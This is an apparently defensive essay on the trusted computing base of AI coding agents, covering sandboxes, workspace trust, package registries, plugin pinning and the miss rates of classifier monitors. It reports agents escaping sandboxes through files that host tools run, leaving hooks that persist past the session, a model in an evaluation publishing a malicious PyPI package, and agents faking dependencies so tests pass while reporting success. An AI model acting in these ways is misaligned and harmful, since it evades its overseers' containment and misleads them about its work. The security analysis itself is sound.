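| Sandbox | What it encloses | What must work |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Bash sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Host kernel, sandboxing tool, network proxy, settings, and the harness |
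| Sandbox runtime | The whole of Claude Code | Host kernel, sandboxing tool, network proxy, settings |
| Container | The whole of Claude Code | Host kernel, container software, settings for shared folders and network |
| Virtual machine | The whole of Claude Code and a kernel of its own | Hypervisor, simulated devices, host software that manages them, settings for shared folders and network |

The first two options use operating system features. On macOS, Claude Code uses Apple's Seatbelt. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap to isolate files and a relay to send network traffic through a proxy. For Codex, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) lists Seatbelt on macOS and two kernel features on Linux: Landlock, which restricts file access, and seccomp, which blocks network access.

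Seccomp is a filter that makes the kernel refuse certain system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, for example to open a connection. The filter adds very little trusted code, but the kernel that applies it stays in the TCB. It only reduces the number of ways a hostile program can reach a kernel bug. In Claude Code, the filter is optional and blocks one type of connection to other local programs.

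Containers also share the host's kernel, and they add the software that sets them up to the TCB. Rashidi cites a since-patched flaw in runc, a widely used program for setting up containers, that let a specially prepared container reach the host's files. He also describes SandboxEscapeBench, which gives models containers with deliberate weaknesses, such as bad settings or excessive privileges. Capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses. Because the weaknesses were deliberate, the results are little evidence about well-configured containers, but they show why the configuration counts as part of the TCB.

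Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation, because a flaw in the agent's own kernel doesn't expose the host. A virtual machine mainly gives the agent a narrower interface to attack. It doesn't necessarily have the smallest TCB, because the amount of code behind that interface depends on the product. KVM and Xen, for example, both depend on a large amount of code besides the hypervisor's core.

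Claude Code can also run in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. The agent then cannot reach the developer's computer, and the TCB for the project's files includes Anthropic's infrastructure. A team that uses Anthropic's models already relies on Anthropic to keep whatever the model reads secret.

The effects of a session can also outlast the sandbox. The sandbox runtime has to let Claude Code write to its own configuration directories, and Anthropic warns that a session could leave hooks, permission rules or tool servers there that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. The runtime blocks some of these paths, and Anthropic tells users to block the others. On Linux, the runtime compiles its own list of protected paths only at launch, so the list doesn't cover files the session creates later. Anthropic therefore advises users to review those files after an unattended run.

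### When a tool can stay outside

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally places tools and their output outside the TCB, except for components that take part in enforcement. An MCP server isn't automatically outside it. According to an earlier study quoted by Hegelich and colleagues, the protocol has no mechanism for isolating a server or limiting its privileges. Anthropic's Bash sandbox doesn't restrict local MCP servers either, so even one that only looks up documentation is inside the TCB for the policies about outside files and the deployment key.

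A tool server can stay outside the trusted computing base if a boundary it can't alter blocks its access to whatever the policy protects, and if no check relies on its output. Developers can meet the first condition by running the server inside the outer sandbox or in one of its own, which Anthropic's sandbox runtime supports. The server is then like a device driver on seL4, which runs outside the kernel. If a policy check uses the date from a tool that gives the agent the time, that tool fails the second condition and must be trusted.

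A server on someone else's computer can't normally write to the developer's disk, so it is outside the TCB for the first of those policies. It is outside the TCB for the policy on the deployment key only if the agent's requests to it never contain the key. If the model can read the key, whether those requests contain it depends on the model.

Some tools belong in the TCB because they hold a secret on the agent's behalf. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox keeps the developer's GitHub token and issues credentials with narrower rights for use inside the sandbox. The proxy is therefore in the TCB for the token's secrecy. The model is outside that TCB because it never has the token, but it can still misuse any right the narrower credentials include.

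## Do the editor, the build system and local services belong inside?

A sandbox limits only the programs that run inside it. But the agent's files are usually in a folder that the developer's editor, version-control program and build system also use, and these often run on the host with all of the developer's rights. Many project files contain commands that these programs run. An editor can start a task when somebody opens a folder, Git can run a script at each commit, and a build system runs whatever commands its recipe contains. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, lists package scripts, Makefiles, Dockerfiles and the workflow files of automated build services among the files that execute automatically with elevated privileges.

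A container keeps the model outside the TCB for the policy on outside files only if no host program acts on what the model wrote. If the developer's editor runs a task that the agent added to the project, the task can change any of the developer's files, even though the container works as intended. The editor is then inside the TCB, and so is the model, because the membership test counts everything a part can get other parts to do. The same applies to the deployment key, which is also on the host.

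*SideKernel* (2026) describes a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on macOS. On the host, it aims to protect only the running system and the files not shared with the sandbox, which leaves out the shared project folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026, for Pillar Security) reports that in almost every escape reproduced across Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, the agent only had to write something that a trusted component outside the sandbox later used.

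*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tested different defences against this problem. Of its 74 scripted attacks, eight left a file in the workspace for a program outside the sandbox, and all eight succeeded against a command sandbox modelled on those of commercial agents. This result probably overstates the risk with current versions of Claude Code and Codex, because the tested sandbox let commands write anywhere in the workspace, while those agents now protect some configuration files there.

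### Background services

A service already running on the machine can also act for the agent. Docker, for example, has a background service that starts containers. It receives requests from other programs through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, and carries them out with its own rights. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands use Docker's socket effectively gives them access to the host. The service would be a confused deputy and would be inside the TCB for every policy that protects the host.

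A service can stay outside if the agent has no way to reach it. On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own private localhost, the address where a machine's own services listen, so it can't connect directly to the host's services. On macOS, one setting opens every local port. Anthropic notes that a command can then act outside the sandbox through any service that doesn't require authentication. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a list of permitted sockets, empty by default, for Codex's network proxy.

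Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers may exempt them. Anthropic warns that an exempted tool has the developer's full access and may act on a file that Claude wrote. Such an exemption therefore brings the model back into the trusted computing base.

### A compiler that may read what the agent may not

A build tool may also need access that the agent must not have, even when the agent starts the tool. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes this problem in a program that simulates fluid flow. The compiler needs files containing a research group's models of materials and chemical reactions. Such models may be unpublished, or under licences that forbid sharing the algorithms. The agent must not read these files, because anything it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

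Roy wants a rule that lets the compiler open the protected files and lets its compiled code and error messages reach the agent, but doesn't let the files themselves reach the agent by any path. "Agent" here includes the model's input, the file tools, hooks, tool servers, the shell and every process the shell starts, because all of them can pass text to the model.

The agent's shell starts the compiler, which runs in the same container and under the same user account as the shell. A rule file can state the whole rule but can't enforce it, and the mechanisms that do enforce rules don't distinguish between the programs reading a file. The container distinguishes accounts and folders, the permission rules match paths and the text of commands, and the sandbox matches paths.

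Roy classified 15 ways in which protected text could reach the model. The sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, both covered two, and neither covered the other five. Most of these classifications come from documentation and reasoning, as Roy saw only two of the 15 refused in practice. Over five weeks, the list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586, but such a list still permits any command that isn't on it.

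The parts that Roy has to trust are:

- the kernel and the container software
- the harness and the model service behind it
- the compiler
- any hooks or policy servers that the user installs
- the build files

The build files are on the list because a recipe determines what the compiler and other programs do with the files they open, which can include printing a file instead of compiling it. If the agent can edit the recipe or choose its options, it can make a trusted program print the secret. Keeping the agent outside the TCB therefore requires preventing it from changing the recipe or its options. In Roy's deployment, only the rule file protects the recipe, so the model is inside the TCB by the membership test.

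seL4's developers could remove their compiler from the TCB by checking the finished binary, because they wanted to know whether the binary was correct. That check would not help Roy, because a compiler can produce a correct binary and still leak the source code.

An administrator could enforce part of the rule in the kernel. Under type enforcement, which Linux offers through SELinux, a table lists what each class of program may do to each class of file. The kernel could then let the compiler, but not the agent, open the protected files. But an agent that can run the compiler and read its output can still read the files indirectly, so something must limit the output too.

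Without administrator rights, a user can approximate the rule with a broker. A second user account owns the protected files and controls the build recipe. The agent may only name a revision of its own code to build, and it receives a filtered reply. Roy calls this filter the actual security control, which puts it in the TCB. The build's output can still contain protected text, so the more output the filter lets through, the more of that text the agent can see. Stricter filtering makes the agent less useful, because an agent that learns only whether the build passed can't use the error messages to correct its edits. A person also has to maintain the recipe.

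Some disclosure remains even if everything works. An error message may quote the line that the compiler rejects, and Roy accepts that disclosure. The compiled program contains the models' numerical constants and the names of routines, and debugging information adds file paths and line tables. Stripping the names and debugging information leaves mainly the constants. Roy's rule therefore allows bounded disclosure and falls short of noninterference, under which nothing the agent sees would depend on the protected files. Roy still uses the original arrangement and has not closed the gap at the compiler.

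### Workspace trust

When build files and editor settings come from other people, the developer has to decide whether programs may act on them. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that when a developer opens a new folder in the code editor VS Code, the editor asks whether they trust its authors. If they do, the editor and its extensions may run code from the project, and the editor doesn't ask again. If they don't, the folder opens in restricted mode. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, this turns off AI agents and features that can execute project code, such as tasks and debugging.

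Coding agents have similar prompts. Codex loads a project's configuration only after the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Anthropic describes a trust dialog in Claude Code and a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers. Cursor supports VS Code's mechanism but leaves it off by default and warns that restricted mode breaks its AI features.

If the developer accepts the workspace trust prompt, the project's configuration becomes part of the TCB, because programs with the developer's rights now act on it. If the developer declines, the TCB still includes the installed extensions and the code that implements restricted mode. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) points out that workspace trust can't stop a malicious extension from ignoring restricted mode.

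Developers disagree about how much protection the prompt provides. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a discussion that followed attacks through malicious projects. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team argued that users who accept the prompt bypass the protection Microsoft built for this case. He defended using a single, general prompt because extensions can also run project code and the editor can't determine in advance what will execute. Critics replied that people click through such prompts, and one long-time user admitted to not knowing exactly what restricted mode does. Imms said the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109, but that a user who trusts a malicious project would still be vulnerable.

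### Does one approval cover later changes?

A project's configuration can change after the user has accepted it. In February 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their command-line agents loaded changed configuration from a trusted folder without asking again. As Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* recounts, all three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability:

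- Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting its ongoing contents, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch bad changes.
- OpenAI replied that the user had already trusted the project, and that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools each added their own.
- Google classed the behaviour as intended. Mindgard takes this to mean that trust belongs to the folder's path, whatever the folder contains.

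Mindgard objects that the dialog doesn't tell users they are approving every future change, including changes by people who haven't joined the project yet. It considers code review too weak a safeguard, because a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a configuration file. It also expects that asking for approval again after each change would add few prompts, since these files rarely change.

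The two sides put different things in the TCB. If trust continues after the configuration changes, the TCB includes everyone who can change it, now or later, and the review process meant to catch their mistakes. If approval covers only specific content, the TCB includes that content, the person who approved it and the code that detects changes. Anthropic's reliance on code review is reasonable for changes that arrive through pull requests, but less convincing for files that an agent writes locally, because a program on the host may act on them before anyone opens a pull request.

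Cursor had already fixed a narrower version of the problem in 2025. It had kept trusting a tool server's entry after the entry's content changed, and the fix made it ask for approval again. Mindgard also cites VS Code as an editor that asks again after changes. However, Microsoft's current documentation limits this to servers from other sources, and servers configured by the project itself inherit workspace trust. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells developers to review such configuration, including changes made by others, before trusting a project.

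OpenAI has since moved partway towards Mindgard's position. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that Codex 0.129.0 began storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the content, for each hook definition that doesn't come from centrally managed settings. Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. The check doesn't cover the contents of scripts that a definition refers to, or tool servers in the project's configuration. Datadog found no equivalent review of hooks in Claude Code.

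*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives a way to describe what such a check leaves out. For a repository R and a task t, A(R, t) is the set of files that the configuration specifies for the task to read. An approval that records the contents of a set of files S is sound if S includes all of A(R, t), and exact if S = A(R, t). An unsound approval can miss a relevant change, and a sound one that covers extra files causes needless prompts. Codex's hook approval is unsound in this sense whenever a hook runs a script from the repository.

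Hossen also measured how often sound approvals would interrupt people. In the history of 20 public repositories, 542 of 5,251 commits changed a file that the approved task reads. If an approval covered all of those files, a person would have had to approve the task again on about one commit in ten. In 296 of the 542 commits (54.6 percent), the file that a person would have approved stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change.

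That rate gives some support to OpenAI's concern about fatigue, but it ranged from about 2 percent of commits for policy checks to 47 percent for workflow steps defined in the repository. Hossen mainly studied deployments, releases and policy decisions, and an agent's own configuration may change less often.

Somebody also has to list the files that each record should cover. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do this, and 59 of 62 records covered every relevant file. Two of the other three recorded a cloud deployment with a correct fingerprint but left out all 42 files that describe what to deploy. A check that accepts the agent's list adds the model to the TCB. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that the check can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs.

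### Ways to shrink this part of the TCB

The simplest remedy is to make configuration read-only for the agent. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from changing its settings, the configuration folders of two common editors, and Git's hooks, and no rule can exempt an individual path. Codex protects Git's folder and its own configuration folder, and an example in OpenAI's *Permissions* also protects development container settings. Cursor requires approval before an agent edits configuration files. It saves other edits immediately, and warns that automatic reloading may execute them before the developer can review them.

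Making files read-only protects only the paths someone thought to list. It can also disrupt ordinary work, such as when Git has to replace a protected file during a merge. A developer can't protect every build script and test this way, because the agent's task may be to edit them.

The developer can restrict the programs that act on those files. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helpers under the agent's own policy where possible. VS Code's agent sandbox can cover tool servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) if the developer configures it to. Claude Code's language servers run outside its built-in sandbox, so they need an outer one. OpenAI suggests using a development container as an outer sandbox, but warns that if Codex's own sandbox is off, a malicious project in the container can steal Codex's credentials.

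Another approach is to keep unreviewed files away from the host's programs. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research agent that works on a temporary copy of the project. It runs the tests with a fixed command, shows the user the proposed patch, and applies it to the copy once the user approves. Ark never changes the original project, so host programs that use the original aren't exposed to the agent's changes until somebody transfers them. If the developer relies on a review before that transfer, the review is in the TCB.

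Commey's design combines several of these measures. The agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, which asks a person before the agent writes a file that other tools are likely to execute. Any program the broker starts runs in a sandbox generated from the policy that the broker enforces. Of the eight attacks that had beaten the command sandbox, the design blocked three and held five for review. The kernel, the broker, the author of the policy and the reviewer stay in the TCB, but the programs the broker starts don't. The broker and its supporting code have 3,164 lines, not counting libraries.

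The prototype runs only on macOS. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. It doesn't protect against files that were in the project before the session and that developer tools execute without any action by the agent. For those files, the developer still depends on the decision to trust the project.

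## What must be trusted about the package registry?

A developer who trusts a project usually trusts its dependencies as well, and most of those come from a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A team can rely on a registry for four different things:

- **Delivering the right bytes:** the file that arrives is the one the publisher released.
- **Naming the right publisher:** whoever released the file really had authority to release it for that project.
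- **Offering harmless code:** the package does nothing its users would object to.
- **Serving only as a source of packages:** an agent can download packages from the registry but can't use it for anything else.

What must be trusted about the registry depends on the security policy. If the policy is that no file outside the workspace changes, a package can be malicious without violating it, as long as the package's code runs only in the container. If the policy is that the merged code does only what the developer asked for, the package is part of the product, and everyone who can change it is in the TCB. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an older finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

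### One dependency and one hash

Suppose a project needs version 1.4 of one library, which has no dependencies. The package manager downloads a file b and records the library's name, version and a hash h = H(b) in a lock file, which fixes the exact packages that later installations must use. H is a function such as SHA-256, which computes a 256-bit hash from a file of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

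At the next installation, the registry sends a file b′. The package manager installs it only if

H(b′) = h.

If an intruder at the registry has replaced the file, its hash won't match h, the hash recorded in the lock file, and the installation stops. The registry is therefore outside the TCB for delivering the correct bytes of version 1.4, while the lock file, the package manager's comparison and whoever recorded h are inside it. A policy that requires the project to build on time still depends on the registry, because the registry can withhold the file.

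A recorded hash shows only that a download matches the file that was first hashed. If the registry sent an altered file the first time, the hash check will accept that same file in every later installation. The hash also can't show whether a given version is harmless, or whether the developer wanted that library.

When the maintainers release version 1.5, somebody has to record a new hash in the lock file. If the agent may edit that file, it can choose another version or another library and record a matching hash. The lock file sets policy, so the model stays outside the TCB only if it can't change the file or if something else checks its changes.

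Pinning old versions is also risky, because it preserves known flaws. *YUL* (2026) describes a check outside the model that looks up each dependency's latest release and blocks the agent from declaring an older one. Of the runs that involved an outdated version, 39 of 42 with Claude Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek ended on the latest release. However, the latest release is the one that other people have had the least time to examine. The check also relies on the registry to identify that release, so the registry is in the TCB for that decision.

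### Moving trust from the registry to the publisher

A hash in a lock file covers only the versions that somebody has already recorded. Other mechanisms also cover new releases, and each of them relies on different people and services:

| Mechanism | What the registry no longer has to get right | What must be right instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lock file | Bytes of a recorded version | Lock file, whoever recorded the hash, package manager |
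| Signature | Bytes of any signed version | Signer's key or identity, certificate authority, the installer's record of who may sign |
| Provenance record | Where and how somebody built the file | Build service, source repository, everyone who can start or change the build |
| The Update Framework, registry's keys | Honesty of mirrors, and how current their lists are | Registry's signing keys and their holders |
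| The Update Framework, developers' keys | Bytes and publisher, even after a break-in at the registry | Developers' keys, and whoever assigns package names to keys |

PyPI supports signatures called attestations, which bind each release file to a hash and to an identity, such as an automated workflow on GitHub. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, the basic kind asserts that an authorised publisher released the project, and protects the file from changes in the registry or a mirror after the build. The signing project Sigstore runs a separate certificate authority that ties a short-lived key to the workflow's identity. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) points out that if PyPI itself announced which workflow published each file, users would have to trust PyPI to serve those claims honestly.

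The publishing workflow itself needs protection. PyPI advises projects to limit who can create release tags and to keep the publishing job to two steps, so that as little code as possible can access the publishing credential. A provenance record covers more of the workflow's history. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that, in the widely used SLSA format, this record identifies the builder and lists the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and dependency hashes.

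A valid signature shows who signed a file, but the installer must also check that the signer is the authorised publisher. If the publisher's identity comes from the registry, this check still depends on trusting the registry to supply the right one. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a flaw in how npm tied packages to their authorised publishers.

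A lock file can provide an independent record. Python's `pylock.toml` format can store attestation data, including the publisher's identity. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a project where an attacker uploaded malicious releases directly. If the project had published with attestations, people using such a lock file would have noticed something odd. However, the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* describes verifying a file against its attestation as a separate step from normal installation, using a tool that its makers call experimental. If nobody checks the signature, the registry remains in the TCB.

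Most signatures also don't show which registry a file came from. Of the five package systems that *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reviews, only NuGet and Hex have a registry signature, and NuGet doesn't enforce it by default. Files also often arrive indirectly. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that a registry's security controls can't give enough assurance once a package passes through a mirror, a corporate proxy or a transfer to an isolated network.

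The Update Framework protects the registry's catalogue as well as its files. Separate keys sign the list of valid keys, the list of files with their hashes, and a short-lived statement of which file list is current. The most powerful keys stay offline, and several keyholders may have to sign together. A client can then reject an altered catalogue, or an old one that hides a security update. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of the evidence that registries offer about releases, cites two Python proposals based on the framework. Under PEP 458, PyPI signs the catalogue, which protects users from a malicious mirror but not from an intruder who controls PyPI's signing. PEP 480 adds developers' signatures so that such an intruder can't forge their releases.

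### Signed code can still be malicious

None of these mechanisms checks what the code does. A provenance record can be accurate even when the code is malicious, because an attacker who controls the project can publish through its usual workflow. In August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of an npm package, all with valid provenance. A month later, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described another compromised package, also with valid provenance.

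Provenance is still useful for accountability. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations helped responders audit the attack on the Python project Ultralytics, both during and after the attack.

If a policy requires code to be harmless, whoever examines the code is part of the TCB. *Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes that people certify software modules before others reuse them, which would put the certifiers in the TCB. Automated scanners can examine far more packages than people can, but scanners for agent skills often disagree with each other.

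### When nobody reads the package name

According to Bagmar and Saraf, an installation is secure if the package comes from a trusted source, its name matches what the developer needs, and its version has no known unpatched vulnerability. Developers can pin hashes, but they found that no part of the usual process compares the name, source or version with the developer's intention. A person running an install command may notice an odd name, but an agent often runs the command without anyone reading it.

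In tests of nine combinations of harness and model, agents noticed wrong names much more reliably than wrong sources, and the same model could do well in one harness and badly in another. A fixed check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap. That check and its list of acceptable sources would then be in the TCB.

Agents also make poor dependency choices when nobody is attacking them. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. Agents selected versions already known to be vulnerable in 2.46 percent of cases. Overall, the agents' changes made security worse, while the people's changes improved it. People may have made more of the updates meant to fix vulnerabilities, so this doesn't show that an agent would do worse than a person on the same task.

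Models sometimes invent package names. An early study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024 found that 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, and 21.7 percent of those named by open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated it with five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions in April 2026. In November, he checked the names against the live registries:

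| Model | Invented, as share of packages named | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

Each model answered about 40,000 questions. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share in the last column partly because it refused 31.51 percent of them. The November check lowered Churilov's earlier figures by about a fifth, mainly because he no longer counted some correct import statements as invented packages. (A Python module can have a different name from the package that contains it.)

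These rates don't directly measure the risk from today's agents, because newer models have come out since and Churilov did not test agents that can look names up. The rates also depend on the prompts. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 prompts to locally run models and found invented names in 0 to 10 percent of routine coding tasks, but in 40 to 73 percent of prompts designed to elicit them. Searching seems to help a great deal. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that Cursor's command-line agent reached the correct code repository in 93.4 percent of cases when it searched first, and used an invented one in 99.1 percent when it didn't.

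A package name that a model invents is dangerous if somebody else registers it. The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented names in common, so registering just one of these could affect users of several providers. But only 25 of 2,282 invented names were on a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

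Hashes and signatures don't help when the model invents a package name. The registry can deliver exactly what the publisher signed and identify that publisher correctly, even though the developer never wanted the package. Raj and Sahu first check whether the name exists in the registry. Once somebody registers an invented name, this check can't show that the package is the right one, so they add a classifier that uses the name and its registry data. If a team relies on this classifier to stop bad packages, it is part of the TCB, even though it can only estimate whether a package is suspicious. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead monitors the model as it generates text, to prevent invented names from appearing.

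If the agent can't obtain a package, it may write a substitute. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested this with small projects that needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to get. In SetupX, a setup agent, all 16 runs without a rule against substitutes ended with tests that passed only because the agent had faked the dependency. With the rule in the prompt, 15 of 24 runs ended the same way. SetupX still reported success in most such cases. In a simpler agent that Matter built, a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem eliminated the behaviour in all 16 runs, across two models. The samples are small, but they show a limit of registry checks, which don't apply to a package that the agent wrote itself.

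### Pinned plugins

Agents also have marketplaces for plugins, which can bundle skills with MCP servers. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a shared format that lets one plugin work in several companies' agents. Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a plugin gets all of the user's permissions. A skill can call a command that runs a script that contacts a tool server, even though the user agreed only to the installation. So without an outer sandbox, the TCB for the policy on outside files includes the plugin and everyone who can change it.

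A marketplace can limit the trust placed in a plugin's owner by reviewing the plugin at one commit (a saved version of its code) and pinning that commit's hash. Later changes to the repository should then have no effect, even if someone else takes it over. According to the security firm AIR, takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents.

On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. In the example with one dependency, this would be like recording h but never comparing it with H(b′). The agents wrongly trusted the plugin's repository to supply the right commit.

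The fix described in Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) is to check the code that arrived against the pin and stop if they differ. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no sign of a fix for Copilot by September 27, and Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users without patching it. OpenAI's public list of changes mentions the new check, but Anthropic's release notes don't, so a user couldn't have learned from them that the update mattered for security.

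AIR points out that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent resolves the pin. The harness's installation code is therefore in the TCB for any policy that relies on pinned plugins, however carefully the marketplace reviews them.

### A registry is also a network service

An agent that installs packages needs access to a registry, mirror or proxy, so its sandbox often has to permit a connection to one. Public registries accept uploads as well as downloads. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recounts an Anthropic evaluation that relied on isolation to keep a model off the public internet. The isolation failed, and the model published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it.

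In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident described earlier, sandboxed agents were allowed to reach a package service that failed to keep them isolated. Correct hashes and signatures would not have helped, because the problem was not in the packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that designers must apply security principles to the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes, and notes that this is especially hard when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

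If a policy requires two agents to stay isolated, any service that both may use is part of the boundary between them. The service's code, settings and network access belong in the TCB, even if the team gave the sandbox access to the service only so that the agents could download libraries.

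## What if the check is made by a model or a person?

An ordinary program can't easily tell whether a developer who wrote "clean up my branches" wanted the shared ones deleted too, so coding agents leave such questions to the developer or to a second language model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

Suppose the sandbox lets the agent connect to the team's repository server, and the policy allows the agent to delete shared branches only when the developer has asked. The server obeys any command from the developer's account, so only the classifier can stop a forbidden deletion. The policy is broken if the classifier wrongly allows one, so the classifier is in the TCB for this policy and for every other policy that it alone enforces.

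The same classifier can be outside the TCB for a different policy. For example, if the container keeps the deployment key out of the agent's reach, no mistake by the classifier can release the key. Fixed rules can also replace the classifier for some decisions. Anthropic says that Claude Code applies rules that deny an action or explicitly require a prompt before the classifier runs. A matching deny rule therefore blocks a command whatever the classifier would have decided.

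### A probabilistic TCB

*Systems Security Foundations* calls a TCB that contains a language model probabilistic, and compares it with the NX bit. The NX bit is a hardware setting that marks a region of memory as data, so that the processor never executes anything stored there. Defences against many older attacks rely on this guarantee, and it is hard to imagine building them on a bit that worked only most of the time.

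One difficulty is that a model has no exact specification. Training a model never to do something only makes the behaviour unlikely, and how unlikely depends on the input and its context. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, because the software picks each token partly at random. Removing the randomness would make the answers repeatable, but nobody would know in advance which inputs produce wrong answers.

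Such a check also can't be proved correct without a formal specification like the one for seL4, and nobody has one for "a command the developer would not want".

The third difficulty is that an adversary can search for inputs that the model gets wrong. Unlike traditional systems, which have a discrete set of instructions with clear boundaries, a model works in a continuous space, where optimisation methods can find harmless-looking inputs that lead to a violation.

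The paper recommends correcting a model's decisions with reliable information from outside the model. Its example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings.

### The arithmetic of misses

If a guard misses each forbidden action with probability m, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is

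1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With m = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives the 63 percent mentioned earlier. For that figure to fall to 1 percent, the guard could miss only about one forbidden action in 10,000.

A harness can limit the number of tries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the harness stops the session and asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. With a 1 percent miss rate, the chance of a forbidden action getting through in one session before the twentieth block is at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A large company may run thousands of sessions.

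Real tries are seldom independent, so the true chance of getting past the guard can be lower or higher than 63 percent. If the guard always gives the same answer to the same request, 100 repetitions count as one try and the chance stays at 1 percent. If an attacker learns something from each refusal, the chance can rise well above 63 percent.

Misses can also cluster. A guard that always misses one kind of action in 100 and stops the rest has the same average miss rate as one that misses 1% of actions at random, but it will fail every time an agent's ordinary work leads to that kind of action. Auto mode's misses show some sign of clustering. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

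Cryptographic checks also have some chance of failure. A random file has a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, about 1 in 10⁷⁷, of matching a given SHA-256 hash. Even 2⁸⁰ attempts would raise the chance to only about 1 in 10⁵³, and designers can make it as small as they like by choosing a longer hash. This bound assumes that nobody knows a method much better than guessing, and such assumptions have sometimes turned out to be false. But under that assumption, it covers attackers who choose their inputs using the best known methods. A classifier's miss rate, by contrast, is an average over a set of test cases, and an attacker can try something outside that set.

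### Published miss rates

Claude Code's auto mode lets read-only tools and edits inside the project run without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reconsiders only what the first blocked, reasoning step by step.

Anthropic's figures show the trade-off between the two kinds of error. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

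OpenAI's Codex uses its reviewer less often, because most actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from within OpenAI, 9,280 ran in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

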